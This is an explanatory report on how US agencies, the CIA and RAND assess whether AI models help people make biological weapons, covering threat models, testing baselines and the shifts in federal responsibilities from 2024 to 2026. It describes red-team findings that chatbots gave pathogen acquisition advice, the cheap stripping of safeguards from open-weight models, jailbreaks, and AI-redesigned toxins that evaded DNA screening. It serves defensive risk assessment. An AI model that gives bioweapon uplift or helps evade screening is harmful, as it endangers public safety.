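# Assessing Biological Risks from AI: The Work of US National Security Agencies, the CIA and RAND

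## The biological risk from AI and the bodies that assess it

Artificial intelligence may make it easier to build a biological weapon. US officials have tried since at least 2023 to work out how much easier, and for whom. The answer affects how tightly companies restrict their AI models, how closely sellers check orders for synthetic DNA, and where governments spend money on defence. No single group can answer the question. Intelligence officers study who might want such a weapon, government scientists and outside specialists test what AI models can do, and RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, contributes both tests and policy analysis.

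### The 2023 White House briefing

In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed US officials in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing. He brought a box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if combined correctly, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande told the officials that such tools could help terrorists choose a biological agent and find the materials for it.

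Casagrande ran Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had hired the firm for more than 150 hours of red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker to find out what one could achieve, according to Semafor's *AI assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a blog post by a pseudonymous chemist, reprints more of the Bloomberg story. According to that story, Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government, and Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had bought the synthetic DNA, genetic material that companies make to order. Nothing in the tubes could infect anyone without skilled laboratory work.

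The published accounts differ on which chatbot was used. Bloomberg's reporters name Claude. In the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Dance writes that Esvelt put the questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT and packed the box himself for a colleague to carry in.

Officials could reasonably conclude from the demonstration that a chatbot of early 2023 would discuss how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, and that an established scientist could buy the ingredients. The demonstration did not show that the recipe worked, because the pieces in the tubes were still unassembled. It also did not show that an untrained person would have got as far, since an MIT genetic engineer placed the order and specialists were on hand to tell good answers from bad ones. There was also no baseline, which is what a comparison group uses instead of the AI model, usually the internet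 alone. Nobody could therefore tell how much of the recipe a determined reader would have found without the chatbot.

Chemjobber made that objection rudely, writing that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, and that university libraries were probably a larger source of useful information than ChatGPT. The steak comparison is unfair, because made-to-order DNA is a real step towards some pathogens, but the point about libraries is a good one. At the other extreme, RAND later published a commentary calling the box a powerful message about how fast AI had "collapsed the barriers" to engineering such weapons, but a box of unassembled ingredients can't support so strong a claim.

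In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, Casagrande (2023) called himself "surprised and dismayed" by the models' knowledge. But he added that red-teaming alone could not show whether that knowledge was enough by itself, or whether a chatbot supplied it better than a search engine or a library. He named the lack of large, controlled comparisons as a major shortcoming of the work so far.

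### Biological weapons and the AI models that might help build them

A biological weapon is a microorganism, virus or toxin that someone deliberately uses to harm people, animals or crops, together with the means of releasing it. An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it, prepare it for release and release it. Failure at any of these broad stages can end the attempt. Gryphon's testers wrote several dozen questions to cover all the stages, because an AI model might help a good deal at one and hardly at all at another.

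Much of the work of developing a biological weapon is physical. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or by watching others and that written instructions do not fully convey. A chatbot can explain a procedure without giving the user the skill to carry it out. AI-generated designs also require laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone still has to make and test an AI-generated DNA sequence before anyone knows whether it does what the model predicted.

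Assessors deal with two kinds of AI model. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, handles many subjects, including biology. It can learn virology without its developers setting out to teach it. Anthropic explains that such a model learns biology from the scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions in its training text. A biological design tool is trained on biological data and predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. It typically produces a sequence or structure that means little to a layperson, unlike the plain-language advice a chatbot gives.

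*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes lowering the barriers to entry from raising the ceiling of harm. General-purpose models mostly lower the barriers by bringing existing knowledge within reach of more people. Biological design tools might raise the ceiling by letting a skilled team make something more harmful than it could before. Until recently, the difficulty of using these tools gave some protection, since a user had to pick the right tool, prepare its inputs, often write code for it and interpret the results.

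That protection is weakening because AI agents can operate design tools on a user's behalf. An agent is a general-purpose model equipped to plan, use other software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could already manage the initial steps. An assessor who tests the chatbot and the design tool separately may therefore miss what they can do together.

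AI tools also differ in who can access them. The companies behind the strongest general-purpose models mostly keep them on their own computers, where staff can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Others release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. Access to the design tools that drug companies build for themselves is already restricted. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads biosecurity research at RAND, said she is more concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes.

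### Three kinds of risk

In a podcast from RAND (2026), Guerra sorts the danger into three kinds, which she calls bioweapons uplift, biosecurity circumvention and bioweapons novelty.

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's or group's ability to do harm, compared with what they could do without it. RAND's category covers AI that lowers the technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring a biological weapon. The motivational barrier is easy to overlook, but a person who would have given up after a month of failure may carry on if an AI tutor is always available. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes an evaluation at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico in which people asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for help with routine tasks such as keeping cells alive in a dish. If people do better at these tasks with the model than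 without it, the improvement is harmless, but assessors worry about the same kind of improvement on dangerous tasks.

Circumvention means using AI to get around the controls that keep dangerous materials out of the wrong hands. The control mentioned most often is synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and what they order. Euronews (2026) reported in June that some companies do this voluntarily and that no law requires it. Microsoft researchers have shown how AI might defeat this screening. They used AI to redesign thousands of toxins, only as computer files, and found versions that the screening software missed. They patched the gaps before describing them in October 2025, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) recounts.

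Novelty is the possibility that AI tools help someone design a weapon that does not exist in nature. In a harmless example published in *Science* in August 2026, scientists used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The experiment shows that AI can design a working virus not found in nature, but it does not establish that AI could do the same for a human disease, where the biology is different and the data may be harder to get.

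The categories overlap, since a redesigned toxin that evades screening is also a new toxin, but they are worth separating because each requires different evidence. Uplift concerns what people can do, so measuring it requires experiments with people. An assessor can study circumvention by testing the screening software. Novelty is the hardest to examine safely, because the decisive test of a dangerous design would be to build it.

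### Why the risk is hard to assess

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to calculate their risk from past cases, as insurers do with house fires, and attacks aided by AI have left even less of a record. In September 2026, The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* noted that earlier examples of AI misuse in biology had generally come from research settings rather than the real world.

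Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) prompted that remark. It describes five cases of customers whose work could have supported biological weapons development. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, reviewed the findings before release and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. But Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and said it did not assert that they intended harm.

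Intent is hard to judge because the same knowledge that helps one person make a virus more dangerous can help another make a vaccine. Biologists call such work dual-use. Even the people doing it can be mistaken about its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Restrictions on dual-use knowledge can also hinder legitimate research. When Anthropic restricted biology on its most powerful model in 2026, researchers complained that the limits were too strict, and the company loosened them that August.

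Secrecy also limits the public evidence. Most of what governments know about would-be attackers is classified, and what AI companies know about their customers and unreleased models is commercially confidential. Anthropic said in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. In a passage quoted by KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, the company added that AI providers see real-world use that even governments do not. There is a better reason to withhold some findings, which are information hazards, meaning true information whose release could help someone cause harm. Esvelt withheld some of his chatbot conversations from publication on those grounds. The most telling evidence is therefore the least public, and outsiders cannot easily check official judgements that rely on unpublished evidence.

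Finally, the models change faster than the studies of them. At a June 2025 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant observed that the research then shaping policy dated from 2024 and had used models from 2022. Casagrande's team also put its questions to older versions of the models it studied, found that they did markedly worse, and concluded that a study one year earlier would probably have rated the risk as low. Anthropic says its tests clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

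Specialists interpret this evidence differently. Guerra said in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said in June 2026 that innovation in biology was still the domain of human beings and that she did not see chatbots producing brand-new ideas. Neither statement contradicts Anthropic's, because being unable to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. Doudna's point also concerns novelty far more than uplift, since a novice does not need a brand-new idea to repeat known work.

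### The bodies involved

No single US agency has ever had charge of biosecurity, and staff cuts and reorganisations since 2025 have scattered some of the people who worked on it. These are the main bodies with a part in assessing the risk:

- The CIA gathers and analyses foreign intelligence, including on who might seek a biological weapon.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, which together make up the intelligence community.
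- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models for national security risks. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Pannu (2025), in testimony to Congress, asked for more resources for its work on biology, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urges it to test biological design tools too.
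- The Energy Department's national laboratories, Los Alamos among them, have scientists and secure facilities for sensitive testing.
- The Department of Homeland Security looks at biological threats to the United States itself.
- The Pentagon prepares the armed forces for biological attack and is using AI to speed up the development of defences.
- The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) handles public health preparedness and funds much of the country's biomedical research.
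- RAND studies the risk, runs its own tests of AI models and proposes policy.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, designs tests of what AI models know about biology.
- The National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science, published a study of AI and biosecurity in 2025 at the Defense Department's request.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models and publishes some of the most detailed evidence available on biological risk.

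## Setting the question: which attacker, which step, how much harm

An official who asks these bodies whether AI raises the risk of a biological attack may get different honest answers, because one scientist pictures a beginner with a chatbot and another pictures a government laboratory with design software. To test any of the answers, the official must first settle who the attacker is, at which step AI might help, how much harm counts, what the attacker would use without the AI model, and what condition the model is in.

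The first three make up a threat model, which specifies an attacker, the steps to an attack and the resulting harm. The approach is older than chatbots. The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) refers to a 2018 framework that combined assessments of attackers with assessments of technology.

The fullest recent public example is RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, released in August 2026. According to RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation started the research itself, without a government client, and paid for it from an investment fund and unrestricted gifts. The team, led by Steph Guerra, narrowed the question by considering only very large attacks and concentrating on preventing a release rather than coping with one.

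### The attacker

Beginners are the largest group of potential attackers, and a chatbot could teach them the most. But they start furthest from being able to make a weapon, so they could learn a great deal and still be unable to make one. People with some training are fewer, but they start closer and each needs less help. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) quotes a former official as saying that AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of success in their experiments.

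Organised groups may have money, time and a wish to kill indiscriminately. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) noted that terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone attackers had repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the weapons are hard to build and use. If that difficulty has held them back, a tool that reduces it deserves attention.

States have the most resources and could do the most with a biological design tool. CNAS nevertheless thought states were unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Assessing the risk from a state therefore requires intelligence about its intentions as well as tests of AI models.

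Guerra's team sorted would-be attackers into six profiles, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a news article about the study. The profiles run from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research is close to America's. The team then assessed what each type of attacker could do at each step of an attack, from the first idea to weaponisation, according to a Homeland Security News Wire summary published under the report's title. This approach helps because attackers can fail at different steps. A wealthy group may have a laboratory but nobody competent to work in it, while a trained biologist acting alone may have the skills but no laboratory.

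### The step

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, divides the route to a deliberate attack into planning stages and physical stages. Getting information from an AI model is part of the planning. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra calls it "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack.

According to ScholarPeer, RAND's researchers describe several ways AI might help along that pathway. A general-purpose model can take the place of a specialist consultant, which might be useful at almost any step. Biological design tools can shorten trial and error on a computer, where work may attract less supervision than in a laboratory. They might also help an attacker get past synthesis screening.

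Planning is the easiest part to test, because testers need only a computer and experts to grade the answers. An attempt with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory, which is a reason to test the physical steps too, but those tests take longer and cost more. Guerra says nobody has a good way to test the whole pathway, so researchers rely on what she calls "snapshots" of particular parts.

### The size of the harm

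RAND's study covers events at least about ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, which would place the threshold near 70 million. She argues that disasters of this size are not hard to imagine because natural diseases have already caused them. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people in less than two years, and smallpox killed an estimated 300 to 500 million during the twentieth century.

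These precedents show that a disease can do such damage, but not that a person could cause it deliberately. Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks used substances such as anthrax or ricin, which harmed dozens of people at a time and did not spread from person to person. A threshold of ten times COVID-19 therefore excludes nearly every attack on record.

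A good argument for setting the threshold so high is that a pandemic could do more damage than all past biological attacks together, and preventing one may justify measures that would be excessive against a poisoning. But smaller attacks are easier to carry out, and AI might make them more common long before it helps anyone start a pandemic. Guerra wrote in September 2026 that AI models could not yet design viruses that infect humans. That is reassuring about one route to a pandemic, but it has no bearing on whether a chatbot could help a poisoner.

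Other organisations set the level of harm differently. *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes an exercise NTI ran at the Munich Security Conference, in which a fictional extremist group uses AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. That toll is slightly below RAND's threshold if the threshold is based on confirmed COVID-19 deaths. The exercise also considers only one attacker, which makes the story clearer but leaves RAND's other five profiles unexamined.

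### Blocking an individual, deterring a state

The choice of attacker matters because a measure that stops one kind may barely hinder another. Controls on information and materials work against people who cannot get them elsewhere. A lone individual who cannot get useful answers from a chatbot, or DNA from a commercial supplier, may have no alternative. A state can employ its own biologists, produce its own materials and train its own AI models. Guerra notes that some actors do not need commercial DNA suppliers, and that others have enough expertise to design dangerous pathogens without AI.

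RAND's answer for such attackers is deterrence, which means persuading them that an attack would harm them too much or achieve too little. A government has territory, wealth and power to lose, but an ideologically driven group may not care about retaliation, so deterrence may not work on it. ScholarPeer reports that RAND's team found such groups fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, and the reverse for states.

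The strategy therefore combines nine measures. The table groups them by purpose and shows the part of an attack that each group mainly affects.

| Purpose | Number | What the measures include | Part of the attack affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-weight models; managed access, which reserves sensitive AI systems for approved users | Planning and design |
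| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of biological products and the customers who order them | Obtaining materials |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models; sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Any step before release that leaves a trace |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning of outbreaks; tracing an attack to its source; rapid outbreak response | The decision to attempt an attack |

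The strategy for preventing a release includes outbreak warnings and emergency vaccines as deterrents, although they are used after a release. An attacker who expects investigators to trace an engineered virus has a reason not to start, and so does one who expects doctors to contain it quickly. Guerra calls the second effect deterrence by denial, and argues that it works only if governments demonstrate their ability by responding fast to natural outbreaks.

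Detection is partly a middle option between blocking attackers and deterring them. A person who tries several AI models and approaches several suppliers may look harmless to each company, but the pattern may be obvious if the companies share what they see. No company can build a system for sharing this information on its own, and none yet exists on the scale RAND proposes.

The strategy is weakest against the most capable attackers. The hardest measures would take more than four years to build, and several lose much of their value if the United States acts alone. To deter attackers, a government must also decide whom it is deterring and how. The National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, which draws on workshops held in 2025, concludes that the United States has no comprehensive strategy for deterrence.

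RAND's study is a plan for defence and does not measure how much AI helps attackers. In RAND's press release, Guerra says that AI "is lowering" the barriers to an attack, while the report's published summary uses the more cautious "might lower". An assessor should start from the second wording, because assessors still have to test whether the barriers have fallen, and for whom.

### The baseline and the condition of the model

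A strategy can cover many attackers and many AI models, but a test of one model requires two more choices. The first is the baseline, meaning the tools the comparison group can use. For members of the public, the baseline is usually the internet alone, so the test shows what AI adds to search engines and online papers. But anyone online can now also use free AI models. To measure what one more release would add, an assessor should give the comparison group the models that are already available.

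Under that stricter baseline, if each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release will pass the test while the total amount of help keeps growing. Using both baselines is safer where there is money for it. Neither is realistic for a state, because its scientists would compare a new model with their own software and colleagues.

Companies train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so an assessor also has to choose whether to test a model with these safeguards on or off. A test with them on shows what an ordinary customer would get, while a test with them off shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated them. Guerra's team found several open-weight models about as capable as the leading models, and Guerra told RAND's interviewer that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The developer cannot put the safeguards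 back once people have downloaded the files, so an assessor should test an open-weight model with its safeguards off.

A closed model, which stays on the company's computers, is worth testing both with and without its safeguards. Users sometimes trick such models into answering, so the result without safeguards is a useful guide to the worst case. But it probably overstates what most attackers would get, because the company can still watch for misuse and close accounts.

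### Rewriting a question so that someone can test it

Suppose a company plans to publish an open-weight model and an official asks, "Would releasing this model help a novice?" The question is so broad that almost any evidence would seem to answer it. A single conversation could support a yes if the model explains something correctly to a beginner, or a no if it refuses. Casagrande's box of test tubes was evidence of this sort, striking but compatible with several conclusions.

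Making the five choices turns it into a different question.

| Choice | In the vague question | In a testable question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | "A novice" | Adults with no laboratory training beyond school |
| Step | "Help" | Completing harmless laboratory tasks within eight weeks |
| Harm | Not stated | A pandemic at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which guides the choice of tasks |
| Baseline | Not stated | The internet and the AI models already available |
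| Model's condition | "Releasing" | Files open to download, safeguards removed |

The official would now ask, "Do untrained adults using this model without its safeguards complete more of these tasks in eight weeks than similar adults who have only the internet and existing AI models?" Researchers would need to randomly assign people to the two groups, give them the same equipment and have judges score the work without knowing who used which model. They would also need enough participants to tell a real difference from chance. Before the trial begins, the official should say how large a difference would change the decision about release, because it is tempting to call any result small once it is known.

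Specialists would still have to judge how closely the trial's harmless tasks resemble the work behind a pandemic-scale attack, because nobody can ethically run the dangerous version. If they answer the testable question rather than the vague one, they have to make that judgement openly, so other specialists can dispute it.

The test would be different for a skilled team. The scientists who used AI to design new bacteria-infecting viruses in 2026 were experts with state-of-the-art equipment, and they designed and tested hundreds of candidates. A test of such a team could measure whether a newer AI model helps it reach a working, harmless design in fewer attempts, which a trial with novices could not show, however many took part.

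### Common mistakes in reading the results

If the novices in the trial did no better with the new model, that would not show that the model was safe to release. A state laboratory already has the skills the novices lacked, and it might use the same model to run design software or check experimental plans. Conversely, a model that greatly improves beginners' work may add nothing to a laboratory full of experts.

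A study should also compare AI with what an attacker could already find on the internet. Otherwise, every correct answer from a chatbot counts as help from AI, even if the same answer is on the first page of search results. RAND made this comparison in a red-team exercise published in January 2024. *Riesgos operativos de la IA en ataques biológicos*, a repost of the findings by Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, records that the models gave some troubling responses. But those responses generally matched what was readily available online, and RAND's researchers concluded that the models did not substantially increase the risk from attack planning. They also wanted to repeat the work with more models and more researchers. Their conclusion applies to models from before 2024 and should not reassure anyone about those of 2026.

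That exercise concerned planning, which people often treat as if it were production. Guerra recalls watching AI models answer questions about biological attacks fluently and with great confidence in a federal exercise a few years ago. She sensibly took this as a reason to monitor the models much more closely, but an attacker with a fluent answer would still have to produce the biological agent. Although laboratory work is difficult, help with planning can be dangerous, because an attacker who can already do that work may need only a better plan.

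## Dividing the work among US agencies and sharing information with AI companies

US agencies have to share what they know with one another and with AI companies to answer even a well-framed question about AI and biological weapons. President Biden divided the work among the agencies in October 2024. President Trump replaced that arrangement in June 2026 with a memorandum whose published text does not mention biology. Congress had already ordered the closure of the intelligence office that coordinated work on biological threats.

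### The 2024 division of duties

Biden issued his instructions in a national security memorandum, a presidential directive to departments and agencies. A president can use one to set tasks and deadlines for officials but not to make a company hand over a model, so companies took part in the testing voluntarily.

The Commerce Department had the central role, through the AI Safety Institute, which is now CAISI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists Commerce as the government's main contact with developers for unclassified testing of models before their release. Under the White House memorandum, the institute had 180 days to test at least two leading models, including for their ability to help with biological weapons, and to issue guidance on how companies should measure that ability. If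 any agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the institute would tell the developer and recommend what to do. It also had to report to the President at least once a year on its findings and on how good the testing methods were.

Tests that used classified information required help from other departments. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified evaluations of biological risk, in consultation with the Pentagon. The Energy Department had to start a pilot project to supply secure facilities and experts. Homeland Security had to provide information on threats, advise on whether the proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results.

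The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake an evaluation for weapons development. A government that checks whether AI can make a pathogen more dangerous may look to other countries as if it wants to make that pathogen itself.

Biden asked for a roadmap and a pilot project on biology, which was much less than he asked for on nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy had 120 days to build up rapid, systematic testing of AI models for nuclear risks, and then had to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The department was an obvious choice for this work because it also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, but no agency was an obvious choice for biology.

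HHS did not have a leading role in testing, although it runs the National Institutes of Health. Biden wanted HHS, the Pentagon and other departments to use AI and powerful computers for defence, such as by improving synthesis screening and developing medical treatments. Neither the CIA nor ODNI appears in the passages on biological risk, so testers would have had to learn about potential attackers mainly through Homeland Security.

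### The TRAINS Taskforce

Much of the joint work on testing takes place in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The taskforce was formed in November 2024, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, an announcement by NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The founding members were the Pentagon, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and to run joint risk assessments and red-team exercises covering biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and hacking.

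By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. NIST gives that number without naming the newcomers, so it's unclear from the count whether the CIA has joined. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has been included from the start because it is part of the Pentagon.

The arrangement saves each agency from inventing its own tests and connects people who understand AI models with people who understand weapons. But CAISI cannot order the Pentagon or the Energy Department to lend it scientists, so the taskforce depends on goodwill and on presidential instructions to other departments to cooperate. Biden gave those instructions in his memorandum, which Trump rescinded a month after NIST last updated the membership figure.

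### What the June 2026 memorandum kept and changed

Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on June 5, 2026. It is mainly about getting the best commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. Trump addressed it to the heads of the Pentagon, Energy, Homeland Security, ODNI and the CIA, among others, but not to the secretaries of Commerce or HHS. CAISI does not appear in the published text.

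| Body | Duties on biological risk, October 2024 | Duties in the published text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through CAISI | Contact with developers; voluntary tests; guidance; yearly report | None |
| Energy | Joint roadmap for classified tests; pilot project with experts and facilities | Partnerships with AI companies; AI for national security missions |
| Homeland Security | Joint roadmap; threat information; help with interpreting results | Help with an AI security strategy and a reserve of outside AI experts |
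| Pentagon | Advice on the roadmap; computing for biosecurity | Partnerships with AI companies; methods for testing AI that the government uses |
| HHS | Computing for biosecurity; help with standards for publishing research | None |
| ODNI | None | Partnerships with AI companies; intelligence on threatening foreign AI |
| CIA | None | Only the duties that all intelligence agencies share |

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* includes two views of how much changed from Biden to Trump. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, writes that Biden routed the testing of leading models through NIST and that Trump has brought it in-house. Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change.

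Horowitz is right about the government's own use of AI. Biden had already left the testing of AI for military and intelligence work to the agencies that would use it. But those tests check whether a system is reliable enough for a soldier or an analyst to use. The testers don't have to check whether the same model could help someone outside the government make a weapon. Biden made Commerce responsible for that question, and Trump's published text doesn't assign it to anyone.

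The gap may be smaller in practice. The Commerce Secretary re-established CAISI in June 2025, so its existence does not depend on Biden's memorandum, and it can still test any model a company offers. A separate executive order of June 2026 deals with early government access to new models. Departments also keep the powers Congress has given them. Homeland Security, for instance, still works on detecting biological agents, and its science officials said in September that new technologies were forcing them to rethink how they do it, as Graham (2026) reported in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*. Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days, and it may cover biology. Even if it does, companies without access to it cannot know which agency is responsible.

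In a new provision, Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, ODNI and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies, a deadline that fell in early October, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted. The stated aim is to protect American AI from theft and copying, and agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises and help vet staff. Officials could also use the partnerships to warn companies about people seeking biological weapons, but the published text doesn't require it.

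### The end of the biosecurity center

For two decades, one office in the intelligence community combined what the agencies knew about biological weapons. Congress established this office, the National Counterproliferation Center, within ODNI in 2005. Congress acted on the advice of a commission that President George W. Bush had set up during the debate over the faulty 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* (2022). The center's staff managed intelligence on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which the CIA, the NSA and a medical unit of the Defense Intelligence Agency helped collect.

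After COVID-19, Congress decided this mission was too narrow. In 2022 it added "Biosecurity" to the center's name and made the center responsible for foreign biological threats, including diseases that could cause a pandemic. The staff now had to ensure that the President got timely warnings, coordinate intelligence collection for public health agencies and find gaps in it. They also had to promote information sharing, which made the center a natural place to connect intelligence on attackers with the agencies testing AI.

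In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that ODNI would absorb the center's core functions into other offices. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives two reasons: the National Intelligence Council, ODNI's group of senior analysts, already followed the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and global health was well outside ODNI's core mission. ODNI expected to save about $29 million a year.

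The claim of duplication is plausible for nuclear and chemical weapons but weaker for biology. Foreign biological threats include deliberate attacks, which are a matter for intelligence whether or not global health is. The center also directed intelligence collection, which a council of analysts who monitor a subject does not necessarily do.

A Senate proposal would have moved the center to the CIA. The move would have kept a dedicated staff and put it close to many of the people who collect and analyse the intelligence, but a coordinator inside one agency may find it harder to criticise that agency's work or get other agencies to cooperate. Congress instead told the Director of National Intelligence to close the center within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, in section 6404 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, passed in December 2025.

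The duties remain in law, and the director of national intelligence must still see that they are carried out and appoint an official within ODNI to oversee them. However, Congress deleted the post of center director and the wording that had made the center the intelligence community's lead on these threats. Congress was still interested in biology, since the same law has sections on senior officials for biotechnology, recruiting people with biotechnology skills, and sharing intelligence about foreign biotechnological threats.

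Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* (2026) reported in April that the center was in its last weeks. It added that the agencies had begun reorganising to cover biological threats better and keep up with China's rapid progress. By June 19, the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, was describing the center as dismantled. The newsletter also accused Gabbard of staying silent about Russia's modernisation of its biological weapons programme.

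Responsibility now lies with Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much expertise he inherited, because Congress asked for the figures on the center's former staff to be reported to its own committees. If the reorganised agencies concentrate on China, they may learn a lot about state laboratories but much less about small groups, the attackers most likely to gain from a chatbot.

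### Who is left at the White House

No department is in charge of biosecurity, so much of the job of coordinating departments has fallen to White House staff. The Washington Post reported in August 2026, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried, that few of these staff were left. According to the Post, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. Under Trump, the White House has relied on a small, changing group that has included a part-timer from RAND, two CIA staffers with little expertise in the field, an Air Force doctor and a junior fellow without a security clearance. At times, nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

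These details come from former officials who spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation. Three of them gave the figure of 30, and two of those three had served under both presidents, which makes a purely partisan account less likely. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* cites the Post for the same numbers, so it does not independently confirm them.

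A White House official did not answer the questions about staffing but said the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The official also called a Biden-era policy on synthesis screening inadequate despite the number of staff who had worked on it. A large team can indeed produce a weak policy, but Trump had ordered a replacement by August 2025, and a year later it had still not appeared.

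The presence of a RAND part-timer and two CIA staffers suggests that the White House was borrowing people to fill gaps. It does not mean that either organisation was running biosecurity policy. People on short assignments can summarise a test result for a senior official, but they may leave before anyone acts on it, and someone without a clearance could not have read the intelligence needed to interpret the result.

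### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a new coordinating body under Jay Clayton, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI.

The Super Intelligence Force's remit includes biology. At their first official meeting, on October 15, its members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of AI models. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, adds that the force's charter singles out biosecurity and threats to the water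 supply, and that its members include officials from HHS and the NSA.

The force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, although the White House chief of staff can extend its work or hand its functions to another agency. At the first meeting, its members agreed to develop a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also raises the possibility of a legal duty to give such warnings. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

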